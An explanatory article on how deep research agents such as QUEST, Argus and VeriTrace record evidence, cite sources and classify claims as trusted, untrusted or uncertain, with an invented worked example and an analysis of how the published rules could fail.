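# How deep research agents track evidence, attribute sources and sort claims by trust

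## What is a deep research agent, and why must it keep track of its evidence?

A deep research agent is a language model that searches the web, reads pages and uses other tools over many steps, and then writes an answer with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity sell such agents, and several universities and companies have published open ones. A conventional search engine returns a ranked list of pages and leaves the reading to the user. Basic retrieval-augmented generation, an older way of connecting language models to documents, fetches one batch of passages and has the model answer from them. A deep research agent chooses each search based on what the last one found, so it can read dozens or hundreds of pages to answer a single question.

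When the agent writes its report, the pages it read early on may no longer be in its context, and a reader who receives forty citations cannot easily tell which are sound. Many agents therefore keep an evidence record, which is a structured store of the sources they have read, the claims they drew from those sources and the status of each claim. A claim here is a single statement that a reader could check on its own.

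### One search, step by step

*QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a family of open agents from Ohio State University and Amazon, gives a sample question: who was the architect of the house where the author of *The Catcher in the Rye* lived for decades? One search is unlikely to answer it, because the question names neither the author nor the house.

The agent first reasons that the author is J. D. Salinger, so it needs to find out where he lived. It then calls a search tool. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026), this tool returns ten results for each query, each with a title, an address and a short description. The descriptions point to Cornish, New Hampshire, so the agent opens one of the pages with a visit tool and gives the tool a goal, such as "which house, and in which years". In QUEST, a second, lightweight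 model reads the page and returns the passages relevant to the goal, a reason for choosing them and a short summary. The agent never sees the page itself. It learns from the model's output that Salinger lived in Cornish from 1953. If the page also mentions two houses in the town, the agent has to search for which one the question means, and then for who designed it. Once it has enough information, it calls a finish tool and writes the answer, with a link to the page that names the architect.

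Researchers call this loop ReAct, for reasoning and acting. Xia and colleagues write its history as a sequence of triples, (r₁, T₁, o₁), (r₂, T₂, o₂), …, (rₖ, Tₖ, oₖ), where r is the model's reasoning at a step, T is the set of tools it calls and o is the text they return. An agent writing a report uses the same loop, but it usually starts by planning how to split the topic into sub-questions and ends by writing up the findings from all of them. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that mistakes carry over from one stage to the next. If the agent misunderstands the task when planning, the mistake affects every later search, and fluent prose in the final report can hide it.

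Research on these agents often uses two benchmarks, BrowseComp and DeepResearch Bench. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose short answers are easy to check but, according to *FALCA* (2026), hard to find by matching the words of the question. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets 100 report-writing tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. Language models score the quality of each report and whether the cited pages support its statements. Scores on BrowseComp have risen sharply. When human trainers wrote its questions, ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research could not solve them, according to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025). OpenAI's announcement of its newer model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 91.5%. Some of the rise may come from leakage, a concern raised in *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026), because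 the questions and answers increasingly circulate in papers, leaderboards and logs.

### Why the history outgrows the context window

In the simplest form of the loop, every triple stays in the model's input for all later steps. Lu, Ye and colleagues (2026) observe in *LongSeeker* that this append-only history grows without bound. But a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Engineers measure this limit in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. The four models that Xia and colleagues tested had windows of roughly 200,000 to 256,000 tokens, and the programmer Simon Willison listed a window of 1 million tokens for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Even a window that large can fill up, since a single BrowseComp question can take hundreds of tool calls, according to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026). If each call adds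 3,000 tokens, about 70 calls fill a window of 200,000 and about 330 fill a window of a million.

An agent's performance can suffer well before its context window is full. Xia and colleagues ran GLM-4.7, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on a sample of 100 BrowseComp questions, keeping its whole history in context. It averaged 28 tool calls per search, and 58.2% of the searches ended with the model giving up or offering a wrong answer that it had flagged as doubtful. Prompting it to keep searching lowered that share only to 57.8%. Replacing the history with a summary whenever it reached 32,000 tokens raised the share of correct answers from 33.8% to 49.0%. Discarding all but the latest tool result, with no summary, raised it to 46.0%. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from removing failed searches from the context, whether or not a summary replaces them.

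Newer models handle long inputs better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on a test of recalling items planted in texts of 512,000 to 1 million tokens, against 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It is unclear how well this result carries over to research, because working from a search history full of half-useful pages and abandoned guesses is different from finding a planted item. OpenAI still gives Astra ways to keep records. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the model can keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows, because repeated summaries may leave out details such as why a fix failed.

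An agent on a long search has to drop or compress what it has read, and either way it loses information. *REDSearcher* (2026) uses the bluntest method, discard-all, which deletes every past step once the history passes a threshold and starts again from the question. Xie and colleagues object that this deletes verified facts along with speculation, so the agent has to rediscover what it had already checked. A sliding window keeps only the last few steps, so it loses older facts in the same way. Summaries keep the gist, but a badly timed one can lose facts that the agent still needs. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* gives an example from a BrowseComp search, in which a scheduled summary interrupted the reasoning and wiped out four facts that the agent had already verified, after which the model could only guess. Repeated compaction adds to the risk. Ruan, Peng and colleagues (2026) note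 in *Folio* that each compaction rereads and rewrites the history it replaces, so the agent is soon working from a summary of summaries.

Other methods are more selective. An agent built on LongSeeker can compress one stretch of its history, delete a useless step, return to an earlier point, or copy out an exact string, such as a figure, name or quotation, so that rewording can't alter it. Once the history exceeds 16,000 tokens, QUEST passes it to a context condenser, a separate model that rewrites it as a record of claims marked trusted, untrusted or uncertain.

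From then on, the agent works from the record instead of the pages. If the record keeps the name of Salinger's architect but loses the address of the page it came from, the agent can still write the name but has no sure way to cite the source.

### Four questions about one citation

Readers who see a link at the end of a sentence may treat four questions as one: does the cited page exist, is it relevant, does it support the claim, and is the claim true? A source supports a claim if it states or implies it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) uses an encyclopedia paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of the album *Wonderwall Music*, November 1968. The paragraph therefore implies that Harrison was 25 when the album came out. The table compares that paragraph with three invented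 citations.

| Claim: Harrison's age when the album came out | Cited page | Exists? | Relevant? | Supports the claim? | Claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | An address that never existed | No | – | – | Yes |
| 25 | An article on the album's recording, with no date of birth | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 25 | The encyclopedia paragraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 24 | A fan page that misprints the birth year as 1944 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

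A hurried reader will accept the citation to the article on the recording, because the link opens and the subject is right. Rasheed and colleagues trace such citations to the way retrieval works. Many systems rank texts by similarity to the query, so a search on whether a treatment reduces a symptom returns papers that mention both, whether they found the effect, refuted it or studied something else. The fan page, by contrast, is cited accurately, so only a second source would expose its error.

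Studies sometimes label these questions differently. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran three tests on each citation, Link Works, Relevant Content and Fact Check, and found that leading models passed the first two far more often than the third. Despite its name, Fact Check compares the claim only with the cited page, so it measures support, and the fan page would pass. Link Works does not quite test whether a source exists, because a paywall, a timeout or a page that its owner has since taken down counts as a failure. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes invented sources from real sources that do not support the text, and deals with the invented ones.

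Checking thousands of citations by hand is slow and expensive, so most studies use a model judge, which is a language model that grades an answer or checks a claim against the text of its cited page. The judge in Fact Check scores a claim 1 if the page supports it or is consistent with it, and 0 if the page contradicts it, lacks the information or leaves the matter uncertain. Onweller and colleagues calibrated this judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments themselves.

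How far to trust such judges depends on what they are judging. Xia and colleagues had one sort searches by how they ended (the model gave up, answered with doubts, answered with confidence, or ran out of room), and it agreed with human experts on 98.7% of 300 cases. Judging whether a page supports a claim is harder. When Xie and colleagues had two judges label 500 pairs of claims and pages as supported, unsupported or unknown, the judges agreed on 91.8%. Most of the disagreements concerned pages that would not open or that supported only part of the claim. Two judges can make the same mistake, so their agreement is evidence of consistency more than of accuracy, and a gap of a few points between two agents' citation scores may partly reflect the choice of judge.

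### Where the ideas come from

The three verdicts common in automated fact-checking, "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", come from *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset older than any deep research agent. Annotators wrote 185,445 claims by extracting and altering statements from Wikipedia, then labelled each claim in a separate round. They could choose "not enough information" even when Wikipedia had relevant information. For example, Wikipedia calls Shakira a Colombian singer, which seems to refute the claim "Shakira is Canadian", but a person can hold two citizenships, and the instructions favoured "not enough information" unless annotators found something more explicit. FEVER also required systems to provide the sentences behind each verdict of supported or refuted. The best early system gave the right verdict on 50.91% of claims, but on only 31.87%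 when the evidence also had to be right, so for about a fifth of the claims it gave the right verdict without the right evidence. Three years later, Rashkin and colleagues defined support for text that a model itself generates. A statement s is attributable to a source P if the system supplies P and a generic hearer would affirm the sentence "According to P, s". The statement has to make sense alone, so "he was 25 years old" must first be rewritten as a full sentence that identifies Harrison and the album. Rashkin and colleagues explicitly do not judge whether the statement is factual, and they leave the quality of the source to other measures.

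Provenance, the recorded path from a claim back to the page or passage it came from, has a separate history in web standards. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) issued its data model for provenance, *PROV-DM*, as a Recommendation on 30 April 2013. It defines provenance broadly, as a record of the people, institutions, entities and activities involved in producing, influencing or delivering a thing. The record is meant to help people decide what to trust when information on the web is contradictory. The model describes entities (such as a web page or a file), activities that use or generate them, and agents that bear responsibility. It also separates use from derivation. For example, a painter may mix a paint that never reaches the canvas, and the painting does not derive from that paint. Similarly, a research agent opens many pages that contribute nothing to its answer. PROV does not specify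 how to establish that one thing derives from another, and Rasheed and colleagues argue that this is the part that matters for research agents. PROV records and action logs can show which searches an agent ran and which papers it retrieved, without showing which passage supports which claim or where two passages conflict. Rasheed and colleagues make a similar criticism of the summaries that agents write to save space, which help an agent decide what to search for next but do not preserve the links a reader needs to trace a finished sentence back to its evidence.

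## How does an agent sort claims into trusted, untrusted and uncertain?

QUEST's context condenser writes a structured record called the Context State. Xie and colleagues print the full prompt that governs this record, along with the prompts for the agent and for the model that reads pages. Readers can therefore trace the rules that put a claim on one list or another and look for cases where those rules would go wrong.

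### What the record holds

The record is a JSON object, text in a fixed layout that a program can read. It lists the agent's searches, the pages it has visited and the claims it has drawn from them.

| Part of the record | What each entry contains | What the agent does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Search queries | The exact query and its purpose | Avoids repeating the search |
| Visited sources | The page's address and a note on what the page confirmed | Avoids reopening the page |
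| Trusted claims | An identifier (T1, T2, …), the claim, its sources and a reason | Uses the claim in the answer |
| Untrusted claims | An identifier (U1, U2, …), the claim, its sources and a reason | Treats the claim as contradicted or unreliable |
| Uncertain claims | An identifier (C1, C2, …), the claim, its sources, a reason and the next action needed | Carries out the action |

Every claim must have at least one source. The condenser cites the URL of a visited page if it can. Otherwise it uses a label, such as "tool_search_snippet" for a claim taken from the short description under a search result or "user_statement" for something the user wrote. The snippet label doesn't identify the search result, so the agent can trace the claim only if the condenser recorded the result's URL elsewhere in the entry.

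All of a claim's sources go into a single list, which doesn't show which pages support the claim and which dispute it. The agent has to find that out from the reason, which is free text of up to about 200 words. There are also no fields for quotations, page dates or degree of confidence. The condenser may include any of these in the reason, but no rule requires it.

*Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) describes a stricter system, VerifyAgent, which checks research hypotheses against academic papers. Each piece of evidence in its record includes a 120-character excerpt copied word for word from a paper's abstract. If a claim is marked "supported" but has no excerpt, the system rejects the record and regenerates it, up to three times. The excerpt may still fail to support the claim, but a reader can find it in the abstract and judge. QUEST's record gives only the address of a page, so the reader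 must look for the passage.

### When the condenser runs and what it reads

The system automatically calls the condenser to update the record when the agent's context reaches a set number of tokens, rather than after each page. Until then, the agent searches and reads with its recent history in full. Xie and colleagues used a threshold of 16,000 tokens in reinforcement learning. In their released code, both the threshold and the condenser can be changed, and the default condenser is GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI. The agent can't choose to revise the record itself, because the system ignores any call it makes to the condenser.

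In QUEST's training data, the condenser ran an average of about once per search for tasks with checkable answers and about 1.7 times for report-writing tasks. The first figure comes from 19,435 searches, which Xie and colleagues split at each condensation into 39,861 sessions for fine-tuning. A claim's status can change only when the condenser runs again, so most of these searches offered few chances to correct a mistake in the record.

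The condenser reads a chronological list of messages, tool calls and tool results, along with the previous record, which is empty the first time. It must reply with only the updated record. The agent then continues from the question and that record, without the earlier messages.

When the context fills up again, the condenser starts from the old record and adds what it finds in the new events. It is supposed to copy old entries rather than summarise them again, which should keep the record from becoming a summary of summaries. But a language model does the copying, and it may drop an entry or change its wording.

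### How the agent uses each list

When the agent resumes, it has instructions to check the record before searching. It can put a trusted claim into its answer without another search or visit. For an uncertain claim, it should take the next action listed in its entry, such as opening a particular page. The untrusted list is for claims that have turned out to be contradicted or unreliable, but the agent has no specific instructions for handling them. On the project's website, Xie and colleagues write that the agent gives these claims lower priority.

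The agent may search further or reopen a page only if the record is insufficient to answer the user's question. The final answer must leave out anything still uncertain or pending, so that every statement is "fully verified".

Under these instructions, a claim counts as verified if a page the agent visited states it clearly, even if the page is wrong. The fan page that misprints George Harrison's year of birth would therefore produce a trusted claim, unless the agent had also read a page with the right year.

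Xie and colleagues give the condenser the main goal of preventing redundant searches and visits, and several of its rules make more sense as ways to save effort than as ways to establish what is true.

### What qualifies a claim for each list

An agent trusts a claim only if a visited page supports it directly, explicitly and unambiguously. The claim must also be specific enough to use directly in an answer, such as a date, a number or a legal limit. The agent must state where and why the matter is settled.

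The untrusted list is for claims that a visited page contradicts and for claims that are "clearly unreliable". A claim that a good source contradicts is probably false, but a claim from an unreliable page may well be true, so an agent has to read the reason to tell which problem applies.

A claim is uncertain if the evidence for it is partial, ambiguous or conflicting. The condenser must write down what is missing and the next step, preferably the address of a page to visit, or else the exact words of a search. If two visited pages conflict, the condenser should also indicate which seems more authoritative. The prompt gives no criteria for authority, so the condenser has to judge whether, say, a newspaper outranks a local history society.

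QUEST's three lists resemble the verdicts in FEVER, the fact-checking dataset, but a claim can be uncertain in QUEST either because the sources disagree or because the agent has found too little evidence. *Beyond Self-Critique* separates these cases by marking claims as supported, contested, refuted or unknown. The difference affects what the agent should do next, since a contested claim needs a source good enough to settle the disagreement, while almost any relevant page would help with an unknown claim. QUEST accounts for this difference in the next action, which the condenser writes separately for each uncertain claim.

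Two rules limit where trusted claims can come from. First, the condenser can't mark a claim as trusted based only on the description under a search result, because the agent hasn't opened the page. It can put the page's address in the next action of an uncertain claim, but it can't add the page to the visited sources. Second, it can mark a statement from the agent's own draft answer as trusted only if a visited page supports it. Otherwise, a guess could become a trusted claim simply because the agent had written it down.

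By contrast, another rule says the condenser must try to extract at least one useful, concrete fact from every relevant page the agent visits. This keeps the record from becoming a list of addresses without findings, but it may also encourage the condenser to record a firm claim when the page makes only a vague one.

### How claims move between lists and merge

The condenser can delete an entry only if it exactly duplicates another entry or the same claim has moved to a different list. Xie and colleagues want contradicted claims to be flagged in the record instead of silently dropped. If a claim is deleted, the agent may spend time finding and checking it again. If the claim stays in the record as untrusted, the agent can recognize the mistake when a later page repeats it.

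As a result, the record keeps growing. Suppose each entry takes 100 tokens, a plausible length for a claim, a web address and a sentence of explanation. Eighty entries would take up half of a 16,000-token threshold, assuming the record counts towards it. The agent would have less room for new pages, and the condenser would run more often.

Claims can move in any direction among the three lists. A claim that becomes trusted or untrusted must leave the uncertain list, so that the agent doesn't keep investigating it. The condenser may also move a trusted claim that later evidence undermines, but the prompt doesn't require it to do so or to recheck the trusted list for such claims.

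The condenser merges two queries only if they use the same words, two visits only if they have the same address, and two claims only if they are the same sentence. When a sentence appears on several lists, the condenser keeps only the highest-ranked copy and merges the sources if necessary. Trusted ranks highest, followed by untrusted and then uncertain. This usually works well. For example, if a claim starts out uncertain and a later page confirms it, the trusted entry replaces the uncertain one.

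Under the prompt's rules, an identical claim should keep its existing identifier, but each list has its own prefix. The prompt doesn't specify whether claim C2 stays C2 or gets a new number beginning with T if it becomes trusted.

### A worked example

The example here is invented, as are the bridge and all the pages. The paper doesn't print a completed record. Appendix K shows example tasks and their scoring rubrics, and the project's README has no sample record either. Real records do exist. The team announced that it had released examples of past sessions paired with the condenser's output, in a discussion on the page for osunlp's *QUEST-35B-MT*, one of the QUEST models on the sharing site Hugging Face.

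A user asks when the Ashmere Bridge opened and how long its main span is. The agent searches for "Ashmere Bridge opening year" and opens a page from the local newspaper, which gives 1931. It then opens a heritage society's page, which gives 1932 and a main span of 210 metres. The search results also include a page from the county archive, which the agent hasn't opened yet. At this point the context reaches the threshold and the condenser runs. It records the query and the two visited pages, with notes such as "Gives 1931 as the opening year", and it sorts the claims like this:

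| List | Identifier | Claim | Sources | Reason | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | T1 | The main span of the Ashmere Bridge is 210 metres. | Heritage page | The page gives this figure in its table of dimensions. | – |
| Uncertain | C1 | The Ashmere Bridge opened in 1931. | Newspaper page | The heritage page gives 1932. | Visit the archive page |
| Uncertain | C2 | The Ashmere Bridge opened in 1932. | Heritage page | The newspaper page gives 1931. The heritage page seems more authoritative. | Visit the archive page |

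The untrusted list is empty. The agent resumes with this record, finds the next action and goes straight to the archive page without searching again. According to the archive, the builders finished the bridge in November 1931 and the county opened it to traffic on 14 May 1932. After a few more steps the context fills up and the condenser runs a second time:

| List | Identifier | Claim | Sources | Reason | Next action |
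|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | T1 | The main span of the Ashmere Bridge is 210 metres. | Heritage page | The page gives this figure in its table of dimensions. | – |
| Trusted | T2 | The Ashmere Bridge opened in 1932. | Heritage page, archive page | The archive page dates the opening to 14 May 1932. | – |
| Trusted | T3 | Builders finished the Ashmere Bridge in November 1931. | Archive page | The page gives the month and year. | – |
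| Untrusted | U1 | The Ashmere Bridge opened in 1931. | Newspaper page | The archive page dates the opening to May 1932. The builders finished in 1931. | – |

The uncertain list is now empty, and the agent can answer both parts of the question and cite a page for each. If it later finds a travel guide that gives 1931, the record already contains the explanation for that date.

If the archive page had failed to open, C1 and C2 would have stayed uncertain, and the agent would have had to keep searching or leave the opening year out of its answer. Most readers would probably rather be told that the sources disagree, which the two pages do support. But the agent's instructions don't cover reporting a disagreement, so an agent that followed them literally might not mention the year at all.

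### How the rules could fail

The failures below are inferred from the published prompt using the invented bridge example, rather than observed. A capable condenser could avoid some of them by using its judgement. Xie and colleagues had human annotators audit the questions, rubrics, scoring programs, final answers and reports in the training data, but not the records.

One explicit page is enough to make a claim trusted, so the agent's answer can depend on when its context fills up. In the example, the condenser received the newspaper page and the heritage page together, so the conflict was obvious. If the context had filled up just after the agent read the newspaper page, "The Ashmere Bridge opened in 1931" would have become a trusted claim, because that page gives the year explicitly and nothing else in the context contradicted it. The agent's instructions would then have been to use the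 claim and not to look it up again. It might well have answered 1931 and cited the newspaper, and the citation would have passed a check for support.

Requiring a second source for every fact would catch many errors of this kind, but the agent would have to visit at least one more page per fact. Some facts, especially the obscure ones needed to answer BrowseComp questions, may appear on only one page. Requiring a second source only for the claims that decide the answer would take fewer visits.

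Suppose the agent opens the heritage page anyway, after the 1931 date has become trusted. The new page is just as explicit, so "The Ashmere Bridge opened in 1932" also qualifies as trusted. The duplicate check compares exact wording, so it doesn't match the two sentences, and both can stay on the trusted list. The condenser receives the whole record and may detect the contradiction, in which case the rule on conflicting evidence requires it to move both claims to the uncertain list. But the contradiction is harder to detect when there are dozens of entries and the two claims use different words, as in "The county opened the bridge in 1932" and "The Ashmere crossing has carried traffic since 1931."

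A looser check than exact matching might merge claims that contradict each other. Software often compares sentences by similarity of meaning, and by that measure "opened in 1931" and "opened in 1932" are nearly identical, so merging them could lose one of the years. Exact matching avoids that mistake, but to catch contradictions, the condenser would need a separate instruction to compare each new claim with the existing ones on the same subject.

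The ranking of the lists can also preserve a mistake. Suppose 1931 is on the trusted list when the agent reads the archive page that refutes it. The condenser correctly adds the claim to the untrusted list but doesn't remove the trusted copy. Because trusted outranks untrusted, the rule keeps the wrong copy. If the condenser also merges the sources, the archive page becomes a source for the claim it refutes, and the agent may cite it in the final answer. Doubts are even easier to lose, since the rule drops an uncertain copy if the claim is on either of the other lists. The ranking works well when the evidence for a claim improves over time but badly when it gets worse, and the record has no dates to show which judgement is more recent.

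The condenser may also attach a note to a trusted claim, such as "Already verified; no further search needed". The note saves effort if the claim is right, but gives the agent another reason not to check if it is wrong. The agent may investigate again only if the record is insufficient to answer the question, and a record with the wrong year looks just as sufficient as one with the right year. The error is then likely to remain until the agent happens to read a page that contradicts it while looking for something else.

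The condenser also receives only what the page-reading model returns, not the page itself. By default, GPT-5-mini does both jobs. Xie and colleagues reduce the risk this creates by asking for passages in their original text, as fully as possible, so the condenser often gets the page's exact wording. But it doesn't get anything the page-reading model leaves out. If the goal of the visit is "opening year", the page-reading model may omit a correction at the bottom of the newspaper page as irrelevant.

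Small qualifications are especially easy to lose. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for scientific research, warns that a hedged finding can become an unhedged one when an agent consolidates its memory. In QUEST this could happen at two points. If the newspaper wrote that the bridge opened "in 1931, by most accounts", the page-reading model might shorten this to "opened in 1931" in its summary, and the condenser would then receive an explicit, unambiguous statement. Even if the qualification reached the condenser, the requirement that trusted claims be specific and ready to use would favour the shorter version. The record doesn't show the change, so the agent can't discover it without reopening the page, which its instructions discourage.

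The wording of an uncertain claim affects whether the condenser can later remove it. In the example, each year had its own entry, but the condenser could have written one claim, "The Ashmere Bridge opened in 1931 or 1932", with both pages as sources. Once the archive page confirms 1932, the condenser would add a new trusted claim, "The Ashmere Bridge opened in 1932". The old entry is not an exact duplicate of the new one, and is arguably not the same claim, so under a strict reading of the rules the condenser would keep it. The agent would then keep seeing an instruction to visit the archive page, although the list of visited sources would show that it had already done so.

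### Why keep a record instead of discarding old context?

Xie and colleagues object to discard-all and to keeping only the latest steps mainly because both methods treat everything in the history as equally disposable. Suppose an agent has confirmed the span of the bridge, doubts its opening year and still has to check the archive. It loses all of this information when the steps containing it are removed. With a record, the agent keeps the span as a trusted claim and the archive check as an instruction.

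This argument is strongest for long searches with several parts. If a question has one short answer and the agent has spent fifty steps on a wrong guess, little may be worth keeping, and starting over could even help. Xie and colleagues accept that the simpler methods may be good enough for an already trained agent working on short tasks.

They regard the same methods as inadequate for training. QUEST learns from long searches in separate sessions, and Xie and colleagues argue that cutting off old context would corrupt the training signal. They don't explain how, but one likely problem arises when an agent reads the heritage page early on and the page has dropped out of its context by the time it writes "210 metres". If the answer earns a reward, the model learns to state a figure without any evidence for it in context. A record keeps the claim and its source available when the agent writes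 the answer.

Xie and colleagues also write that the condenser "ensures that no verified knowledge is lost" from one compression to the next. The published rules require the condenser to carry every entry forward, but they can't guarantee that it does. A fact that the condenser fails to extract from a page also never enters the record. Researchers could measure both kinds of loss in the released examples of the condenser's output by comparing each record with the session before it and with the record that follows.

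QUEST's online demo uses the condenser by default, but users can choose to keep the full history, discard everything or keep only the latest tool result. Xie and colleagues varied the method by task and, following earlier work, used discard-all for the headline comparison with proprietary agents on BrowseComp.

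## How else do agents record evidence and the claims it bears on?

QUEST's record doesn't separate the pages that support a claim from those that dispute it. Argus, published in May 2026, links each piece of evidence to the claims it supports or contradicts. VeriTrace, published the same month, files findings under the concepts the agent is investigating and tracks what the agent still needs to find out about each one. Several other agents store evidence carefully but don't label any claim as sound or doubtful.

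### Argus: a graph of evidence and claims

*Argus* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two kinds of agent. A Searcher takes one query, runs the usual loop of reasoning, searching and reading, and returns its whole history with an answer and a short rationale. The Navigator reads the Searchers' histories, builds a graph from them, chooses the next searches and writes the final answer. Searchers can't see the graph or communicate with each other, so any number of them can run at once.

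The graph has three parts:

G = (E, C, A), where A ⊆ (E ∪ C) × C × {+1, −1}

E is the set of evidence nodes, each holding a finding and the address of the page it came from. C is the set of claims, the tentative conclusions Searchers draw along the way, including their final answers. A is the set of links, each running from a piece of evidence or a claim to another claim and marked +1 for support or −1 for contradiction.

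Because one claim can support another, the graph can show reasoning with several steps. In the example of George Harrison's age, his date of birth and the album's release date could be two claims, each with its own evidence, and both would support the claim that he was 25. The links can't form a circle, so two claims can't support each other. Links never point at evidence, so the graph can show that a claim conflicts with a page, but it can't record that the page itself is unreliable.

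When several Searchers open the same page, the Navigator merges their evidence by web address, so the page counts as one source. This doesn't catch text copied to other addresses. If ten websites reprint the same press release, the Navigator has to detect separately that they aren't independent sources.

After each round of searches, the Navigator labels every claim supported, contradicted or unverified. It weighs how strongly the evidence supports the claim, how many different pages the evidence comes from and whether anything contradicts the claim, but it has no fixed rule such as two pages for and none against. One good source can therefore outweigh several poor ones, but a reader can't work out the label from the links alone.

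The Navigator then checks the whole graph for gaps and writes a query for each one it chooses to fill. The query for an unverified claim is meant to find an independent source that would corroborate it. For a contradicted claim, the aim is to find a source with enough authority to settle the conflict. If no claim addresses some part of the user's question, the Navigator writes a query about that part. The queries go out as a batch, each to its own Searcher, and the Navigator adds the results to the graph. It repeats the process until it judges the graph complete or reaches its limit on the number of Searchers.

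Before answering, the Navigator discards everything except the question and a summary of the graph. The summary groups the evidence by source and gives each claim's label, with signals of how well corroborated or uncertain the claim is. In the largest test, which started with 64 Searchers, the Searchers used 25.6 million tokens and the summary took up only 21,500. A summary this short lets the system use so many Searchers without overfilling the Navigator's context window. But the Navigator doesn't go back to the pages when it writes, so any qualification it left out of the graph is lost.

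### How Argus corrected a wrong answer

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a label changes. The task is to identify who received a "special mention" in the acknowledgements of a thesis submitted to a US university between 2018 and 2020. The clues are that the thesis's author had won the Saint Elmo Brady Award at the University of Rhode Island, the author's adviser had appeared on a local business newspaper's "40 Under Forty" list, and the person thanked had contributed to two books published in 2017.

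The first Searcher found an award winner, Jesse Duroha, on a page that also mentioned an adviser from the list, and gave Duroha as the answer. This was doubtful because the award was a clue to the thesis's author, while the question asked for the person the author had thanked. The Navigator recorded "Jesse Duroha is the answer" as a claim. Two sources corroborated it, but the Navigator labelled it unverified because no evidence yet addressed the date of the thesis or the books. The label therefore reflected how much of the question the evidence covered, as well as how many pages agreed.

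The Navigator sent three queries to find out whether Duroha met all the conditions, when Duroha had submitted the thesis, and whether any other student at the university fitted the description. The search for other students found a 2019 thesis by Rassoul Diouf, which gives a special mention to Nicholas Constant. It also confirmed that Diouf's adviser had been on the newspaper's list and that Constant had contributed to two books in 2017.

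Duroha's thesis turned out to be from 2023. The Navigator linked this and five other pieces of evidence to the Duroha claim as contradictions and relabelled the claim "contradicted". It labelled the Constant claim "supported", with one piece of evidence for each condition and none against it. The Navigator found Constant by searching for a rival answer, which goes further than looking for a source to corroborate the existing one. If it had searched only for information about Duroha, it might have rejected him without finding Constant.

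### VeriTrace: findings filed by concept

*VeriTrace* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph as its record. It is designed for long reports, where an agent has to work out which questions to ask as well as how to answer them. Each node is a concept, such as "main research teams" in a report on mathematics and quantum computing. Each link between concepts holds a question for the agent to investigate, such as what those teams work on.

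Every concept has a list of criteria that describe what the agent needs to find out. Some are core criteria and the rest are supplementary. The concept's state depends on the core criteria:

- **Unknown:** the agent has no findings about the concept.
- **Partial:** it has some findings, but they don't yet meet all the core criteria.
- **Known:** its findings meet every core criterion.

A language model called the graph manager decides which criteria the findings meet. A concept is "known" when the agent has an answer to each core question, whether or not the answer is true. Source credibility isn't part of the definition, so a concept can become known from weak pages. The agent can start writing once no concept is unknown and no question is still waiting for its first search, even if some concepts are only partial.

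The graph manager also sorts each new finding by whether it meets a criterion, repeats something the agent already has, contradicts an earlier finding or is unexpected. An unexpected finding must help answer the user's question and fall outside all the criteria. In a sample run on how the world's wealthiest governments invest, the agent learned that state pension funds may be larger than national sovereign wealth funds, a possibility its criteria hadn't covered.

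### How two scores select five search strategies

A model called the reader rates every page from 1 to 5 on five qualities: currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. They come from the CRAAP test, a checklist for judging sources that Sarah Blakeslee published in 2004. VeriTrace combines the ratings into two scores:

relevance score = 0.30 × currency + 0.70 × relevance

credibility score = 0.40 × authority + 0.35 × accuracy + 0.25 × purpose

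In the run on government investment, the reader gave an annual report from Norway's sovereign wealth fund manager, NBIM, ratings of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3. These ratings gave the report a relevance score of 4.00 and a credibility score of 4.15. The system averages each score over the pages it has read for a concept, up to the latest 50, and counts an average of 3.5 or more as high.

Keeping the scores separate helps the agent decide what to do next. An official report on the wrong subject and an anonymous blog post on the right one might get similar overall scores, but the agent needs a different topic in the first case and a better source in the second. VeriTrace checks the conditions below in order and uses the first strategy that applies.

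| Strategy | Condition | Next search |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute | A paywall, login or similar barrier blocked a page | Look for the information in another type of source |
| Exploit | The pages are relevant and credible | Ask a narrower question of the same kind of source |
| Verify | The pages are relevant but not credible | Ask the same question of a more authoritative kind of source |
| Pivot | The pages aren't relevant, but they contain a promising unexpected finding | Follow the unexpected finding |
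| Explore | None of the above | Try broader keywords or another language |

For NBIM, the agent read thirteen pages that averaged 3.9 for relevance and 4.4 for credibility, so it chose exploit. It then searched NBIM's own guidelines for the numerical thresholds at which the fund excludes a company.

The order of the conditions may cause trouble, because a single blocked page is enough to mark a concept as having a barrier. If the system follows the rule literally, one paywalled article would trigger substitute, and the agent would switch to another type of source even when a dozen open pages had answered the question well.

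If a verify search also returns pages with low credibility, the planner (the model that chooses searches) stops looking for an authoritative source. It accepts the relevant pages and relies on how many of them agree. This is reasonable for subjects that only blogs and forums cover, but it has the same weakness as counting web addresses in Argus, because pages that agree may have copied one another.

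### What VeriTrace does with contradictions and old findings

When a new finding conflicts with an old one on the same criterion, the graph manager adds an entry to the concept's list of contradictions. The entry gives the criterion, the old and new claims, a reason for preferring one and a field called "kept", which must be "old" or "new". The graph manager can explain its doubts in the reason, but it has to keep one claim. QUEST, by contrast, can leave both claims uncertain until the agent finds better evidence.

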